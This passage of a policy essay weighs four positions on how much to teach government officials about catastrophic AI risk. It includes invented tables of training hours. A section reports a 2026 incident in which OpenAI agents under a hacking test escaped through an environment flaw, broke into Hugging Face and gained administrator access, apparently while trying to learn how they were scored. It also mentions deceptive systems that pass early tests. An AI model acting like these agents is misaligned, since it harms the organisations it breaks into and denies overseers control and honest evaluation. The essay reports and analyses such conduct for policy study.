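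Such a trial would need about 500 officials to have a good chance of detecting a modest difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, and more if it assigned whole offices rather than individuals. Stanford's boot camp has about 25 participants a year, so it would take two decades to reach 500. GSA had thousands of registrants in the autumn of 2024 alone, and Schiff and Schiff have already shown that researchers can randomise offers to thousands of legislative offices.

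## The dispute over alarmism and complacency

Nobody has run such a trial, so people who disagree about teaching catastrophic risk argue mostly from their views of AI itself. Some fear that officials will learn about the gravest dangers too late, while others fear that frightened officials will write bad laws or neglect people whom AI already harms. The best-known texts for the four main positions deal with research, regulation and economic policy rather than courses for officials, so what each position implies for a syllabus is partly inference.

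### Four positions

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are the best-known researchers who want governments to prepare for severe risk now. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and several researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) with them, so the concern isn't only American or only technical. The core of the argument, given in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) by Bengio and others, is that an unlikely event can deserve as much worry as a common one if its consequences are bad enough, though people tend to dismiss unlikely events as unrealistic. The paper concentrates on loss of control because the harm could extend to human extinction, and it acknowledges that opinions on the probability vary.

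Governments usually learn by fixing the rules after something goes wrong, which doesn't work if the harm is irreversible. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI under uncertainty, makes a case for early preparation that doesn't require predicting a catastrophe. It assumes a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years, and deep uncertainty about what such systems will be able to do. It concludes that governments should build the capacity to oversee AI before they know exactly what they will need it for. Training officials is part of building that capacity, and it can't be done in the week after a crisis.

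The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, argues that attention should go to harms that have already happened. DAIR (2023) was responding to a Future of Life Institute open letter that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. DAIR lists the harms as exploited workers, data taken without permission, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. It argues that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the products can do and shifts responsibility from the builders to the machines. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, made the same point in PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), calling the idea that AI agents have their own intentions "a very convenient framing" for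 OpenAI.

A course like this would start with documented harms, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams. These harms have victims and court records, so an official can check the lecturer's claims.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out a different view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society as much as electricity did, but over decades, because a new method has to become a product and then people have to change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Electric power took nearly 40 years to raise productivity noticeably, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around it.

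For severe risks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning the capacity to take a shock and keep functioning. They would strengthen hospitals, software and laboratory suppliers, and they oppose limiting who can have powerful models. Their list of policies that would help however AI turns out includes more technical expertise in government and better AI literacy, so they favour training officials in general. Narayanan told Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* that the gravest scenarios were valid things to worry about and that he was glad people were researching them.

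The American government has argued since 2025 that falling behind is the larger danger. At the Paris summit that February, Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI (*JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). He had come to talk about "AI opportunity". R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed that phrase as a rejection of European caution. Vance also raised risks in the speech, accusing hostile states of using AI to rewrite history, watch users and censor speech, and of stealing it to strengthen their armies (Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*).

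Falling behind could also be hard to reverse. A country that lost its lead to an authoritarian rival might have little say over how anyone used the technology, however well its officials understood the dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor partly share a domestic version of this argument, which is that if agencies adopt AI too slowly, private companies may end up doing the work of government with less accountability.

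### How strong the evidence is

The argument from severity is based on expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI-assisted pandemic would kill ten million people and has a 1% chance of happening this decade. The expected toll is 100,000 deaths, which would justify a good deal of class time. At a 0.01% chance, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths.

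Narayanan and Kapoor reject this way of making policy. Insurers can price car accidents because they have records of many similar ones, and a poker player can calculate the odds because the rules are fixed. There are no past cases of an AI catastrophe and no exact model of one, so experts' estimates are personal judgements and often differ by orders of magnitude, like the two in the example. A training office could use expected deaths to justify almost any timetable.

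Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts against its developer's or user's intent, "speculative". They mean that the true risk may or may not be zero, and that further research could show which. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements settled the question. The comparison supports teaching the subject, perhaps more than they intended. Astronomers watched the asteroid closely while the odds were uncertain, and officials could usefully learn which observations would raise or lower the odds for AI.

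The two sides disagree about whether those observations would come in time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a dangerous system to fail in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because someone wanted them quickly would soon be withdrawn for repair. Those who fear superintelligence reply that a deceptive system could behave well in every early test and misbehave later. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect deception.

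The gap is narrower on catastrophic misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that bioweapons are a real danger, but they wouldn't call AI-assisted bioterrorism an AI risk, just as they wouldn't call it an internet risk, because the best defences restrict materials and equipment. The journalist Derek Thompson disagrees, writing that cars changed the world but didn't turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses. He thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities may justify stopping companies from selling some products.

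In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor respond by citing the history of automated tools for finding software flaws. Those tools have outperformed people for years and anyone could download them, yet defenders gained more from them than attackers did. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that earlier transitions caused harm, such as when 15-year-olds could take down major websites. This part of the dispute is about remedies, so a course could explain, without taking a side on superintelligence, how AI might help someone make a pathogen.

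### What an hour on catastrophe displaces

DAIR objects to talk of future catastrophe partly because it draws attention away from people AI is harming now. In experiments with headlines, Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of such distraction in individual readers, but a course has limited hours, and time given to future catastrophe is not available for present harms. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that if AI is a normal technology, then inequality, job losses, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than the catastrophic scenarios. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, adds that their argument leaves room for laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

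The downside of adding an hour on catastrophic risk depends on which class it replaces. In 2024, GSA could have replaced one of its three classes on foundation models with a class on biological weapons and kept every class on bias, privacy and rights. Supporters of faster AI adoption would then have had more reason to complain than DAIR.

The charge that catastrophe scenarios serve AI companies fits some publicity better than it fits courses. Google.org supports Apolitical's campus, for example, which leaves out severe harm. Companies may benefit from making their models sound powerful to investors and harmless to government customers. If so, we would expect them to discuss extinction in interviews and productivity in training sessions.

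### Whether officials can act on it

A benefits manager can do nothing about a training run in a data centre. If the only ways to reduce severe risk are to slow AI development or license models, a class on that risk is useful only to legislators, regulators and a few national security staff.

Resilience involves many more people. In their reply to Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest screening orders for synthetic biological material, tracking access to dangerous substances and testing the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids. Because public employees run or oversee many of these services, the position most sceptical of superintelligence gives the most officials a role in reducing catastrophic risk.

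The weakness of this answer is that someone has to pay for and coordinate the work, so officials would need money and authority as well as better training. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the federal government is bad at such work after decades of added procedures and veto points. As of May 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action even on measures both camps supported, such as audits and transparency rules.

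Ball (2026), in *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough*, also blames a lack of urgency in Washington. Ball and his co-author, who come from different parties and guided AI policy under different presidents, agree that AI already poses immediate risks to national security and that the United States is competing with authoritarian powers for control of AI's future. An official could accept both claims, so a course doesn't have to choose between teaching about competition and teaching about catastrophic risk.

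### Whether a short course can get it right

Short courses rely on analogies, which can mislead. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, Joshua Joseph, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, says that he and two colleagues teach students about AI agents that no one controls, and that they compare these agents to animals that people domesticate. He also explains where the comparison fails. People picture harm from an animal as a single violent act, while harm from agents might build up from many actions that each look nearly harmless, so a student who remembered only the comparison would look for violent acts rather than gradual harm.

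Reassurance can be just as crude as alarmism. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan asks how prepared the world is for catastrophic risks and answers that "we have work to do but we're on track". This is a fair summary of his view, but an official who saw only that slide would not learn that anyone disputes it.

Aalborg University in Denmark teaches the disagreement itself. Its course page covers whether AI is normal, in which case Denmark could adapt its existing rules, or exceptional, in which case it might need new institutions. The page recommends assigning only Parts I and IV (about 6,500 words) of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Their analysis of accidents, misuse and misalignment is in Part III, so students who follow the recommendation read the policy conclusions without most of the argument about risk.

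Teaching a midpoint between the two views would be quicker but probably wrong. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid progress. Their original essay describes how some policies reduce one danger but worsen another. For example, sharing models openly spreads power and helps defenders, but would be reckless if a model could escape human control. A lecturer could teach that trade-off accurately in an hour, and it would be more useful to a legislator than an average of experts' probability estimates.

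### What the Hugging Face breach changed

Before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI had instructed a model under test to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", and a flaw in the test environment gave the model internet access, according to Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Hugging Face noticed and announced the intrusion before OpenAI identified its own models as the cause, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that OpenAI's alarm did not go off until 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of the company's computing clusters.

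The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and reached five datasets. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. According to early reports, the agents were looking for the answers to their test, but METR concluded after an investigation in August that they were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring them.

The laboratories then paused some of their own work. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic had found that its system "gained unauthorized access to the real systems" of other organisations, in words Newport quotes in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment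 and security efforts* (August 2026). In late September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models.

The breach gave supporters of early preparation the most obvious reason to feel vindicated. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called it the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out. Toner (2026) added that developers had long privately expected something like it. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, conceded that the attack did little damage but argued that a hospital or bank with weaker security might have fared far worse. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, went further and wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Nobody has defined the halfway point to a takeover, so her figure is better evidence of how alarmed she was than of the risk.

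Gebru made a different and scathing criticism. She called OpenAI's announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing" that underplayed how serious the matter was, according to Combs (2026) in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*. Others called the whole attack a stunt. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* replied that OpenAI had lost control of its models, had failed to notice for several days and had ended up involving law enforcement. That would be a damaging way to seek publicity. But a company can be careless and then profit from the story, which is closer to what Khlaaf argues.

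In her interview with PBS, Khlaaf said OpenAI had given agents an impossible hacking task, the tools to attempt it and an insecure environment that nobody was monitoring. She also pointed out that METR's investigators saw the agents' messages and written reasoning but not the system logs. She doesn't deny that AI could cause a runaway catastrophe. She said a nuclear reaction can also get out of control, and that the cause would be negligence rather than the plant's intelligence.

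Her account is compatible with the fear of loss of control, since the lack of monitoring let these agents act outside human direction. The breach is therefore good evidence that a leading company can neglect basic precautions, but weaker evidence that AI can defeat good ones. The pauses don't settle which account is right, since a company would stop to repair its safeguards in either case. The carelessness is enough to alarm an official, because the company might be just as careless with a more capable model.

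*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, a September 2026 essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, contains the clearest change of mind. They write that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. The first admission weakens their argument from slow diffusion, because a model can do harm in testing before any customer has adopted it.

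They still think society had a warning, because the agents misbehaved while far from causing serious harm and were poor at hiding it. In their view, known methods would have prevented the breach but will fall behind unless companies invest in them. They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

Other sceptics have separated the question of intent from that of danger. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* says there is little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but warns that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. Archer (2026) makes the same distinction in the text of *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*.

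The breach also makes it harder to exclude loss of control from a course on documented harms, because investigators have now documented a case of agents acting outside human direction. DAIR could still reasonably rank loss of control below harms to individuals, since the known victims were companies. The *Congressional Open Letter* (2026) from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, treats the two concerns together. It calls the breach an unprecedented demonstration that frontier systems need better testing, and traces the incident to OpenAI's decisions.

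Vance's account of risk fits the breach less well, because the attack came from an American company's software and involved no foreign adversary. Supporters of adoption can answer that defenders need AI too. OpenAI and other laboratories made a similar argument in an open letter on cyber defence, and Khlaaf replied that OpenAI was selling a solution to a problem it had created.

### An illustration: six hours for two officials

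Suppose a training office has six hours to teach a procurement officer who buys software for a city, and another six for a committee staffer drafting an AI bill. The invented tables below show one plausible way supporters of each position in the dispute might divide the hours. Nobody mentioned above has proposed these figures.

For the procurement officer:

| Subject | Prepare early | Documented harms | Normal technology | Adoption and competition |
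|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use and productivity | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Reliability and security of deployed systems | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Bias, privacy and rights | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wider social and economic effects | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Strategic competition | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Frontier and catastrophic risk | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

For the committee staffer:

| Subject | Prepare early | Documented harms | Normal technology | Adoption and competition |
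|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use and productivity | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Reliability and security of deployed systems | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Bias, privacy and rights | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wider social and economic effects | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Strategic competition | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Frontier and catastrophic risk | 3.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

People on every side of the dispute would teach different audiences different things. Even someone who fears extinction would want a procurement officer to spend most of a training day on testing, contracts and privacy. Someone who mainly wants faster adoption would still have to tell a staffer about dangerous models, because the Action Plan calls for testing them for national security risks.

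All four courses could teach the procurement officer the same case. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that the company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. It failed partly because it used a doctor's prescription of antibiotics as a clue, and by then the doctor had already begun treating the sepsis. A buyer who had studied the case would know to ask for test results from real use. DAIR could teach it as a documented harm, a supporter of adoption could teach it as a bad purchase, and someone worried about frontier models could use it to show how misleading a good test score can be.

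If the city were buying AI agents, people holding any of the four positions would probably also agree that the contract should require a record of what each agent did, no more access than the task required, and prompt notice if something went wrong. The Hugging Face breach is a good reason for all three terms, whether the lecturer blames the agents or the company.

The staffer's course could begin by asking what a bill is meant to prevent, a question from Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), which sorts AI policies by the harm they address. The class could then work through the AI Kill Switch Act, Lieu and Moran's bill on shutting down dangerous systems.

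According to Joseph, shutting off a dangerous agent requires tracing the harm to it, finding the hardware it runs on and whoever is responsible, and having a way to force that hardware off. OpenAI ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it could have stopped them, but for days it didn't know what they were doing. A staffer who compared the bill with the breach would see that requiring an off switch achieves little without also requiring monitoring.

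The staffer would also learn from the breach what the law requires companies to report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that American state laws may be poorly equipped for such events, and that the European duty to report also has important limits. It cites two more incidents that became known only later, including a breach of an Australian government health portal in June 2026.

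The participants in this dispute agree more about what the staffer should understand than about what the bill should say. Khlaaf wants compulsory audits by independent auditors whom the company does not choose. Narayanan and Kapoor list incident reporting and whistleblower protection among the measures that would help however AI develops. The administration has preferred voluntary evaluations, and its supporters would probably resist both the compulsion and the liability. All of them could use a staffer who can read an audit. The remaining disagreement is over whether to spend one hour or three and a half on frontier risk, and most of the extra time would go to systems that nobody has built yet.
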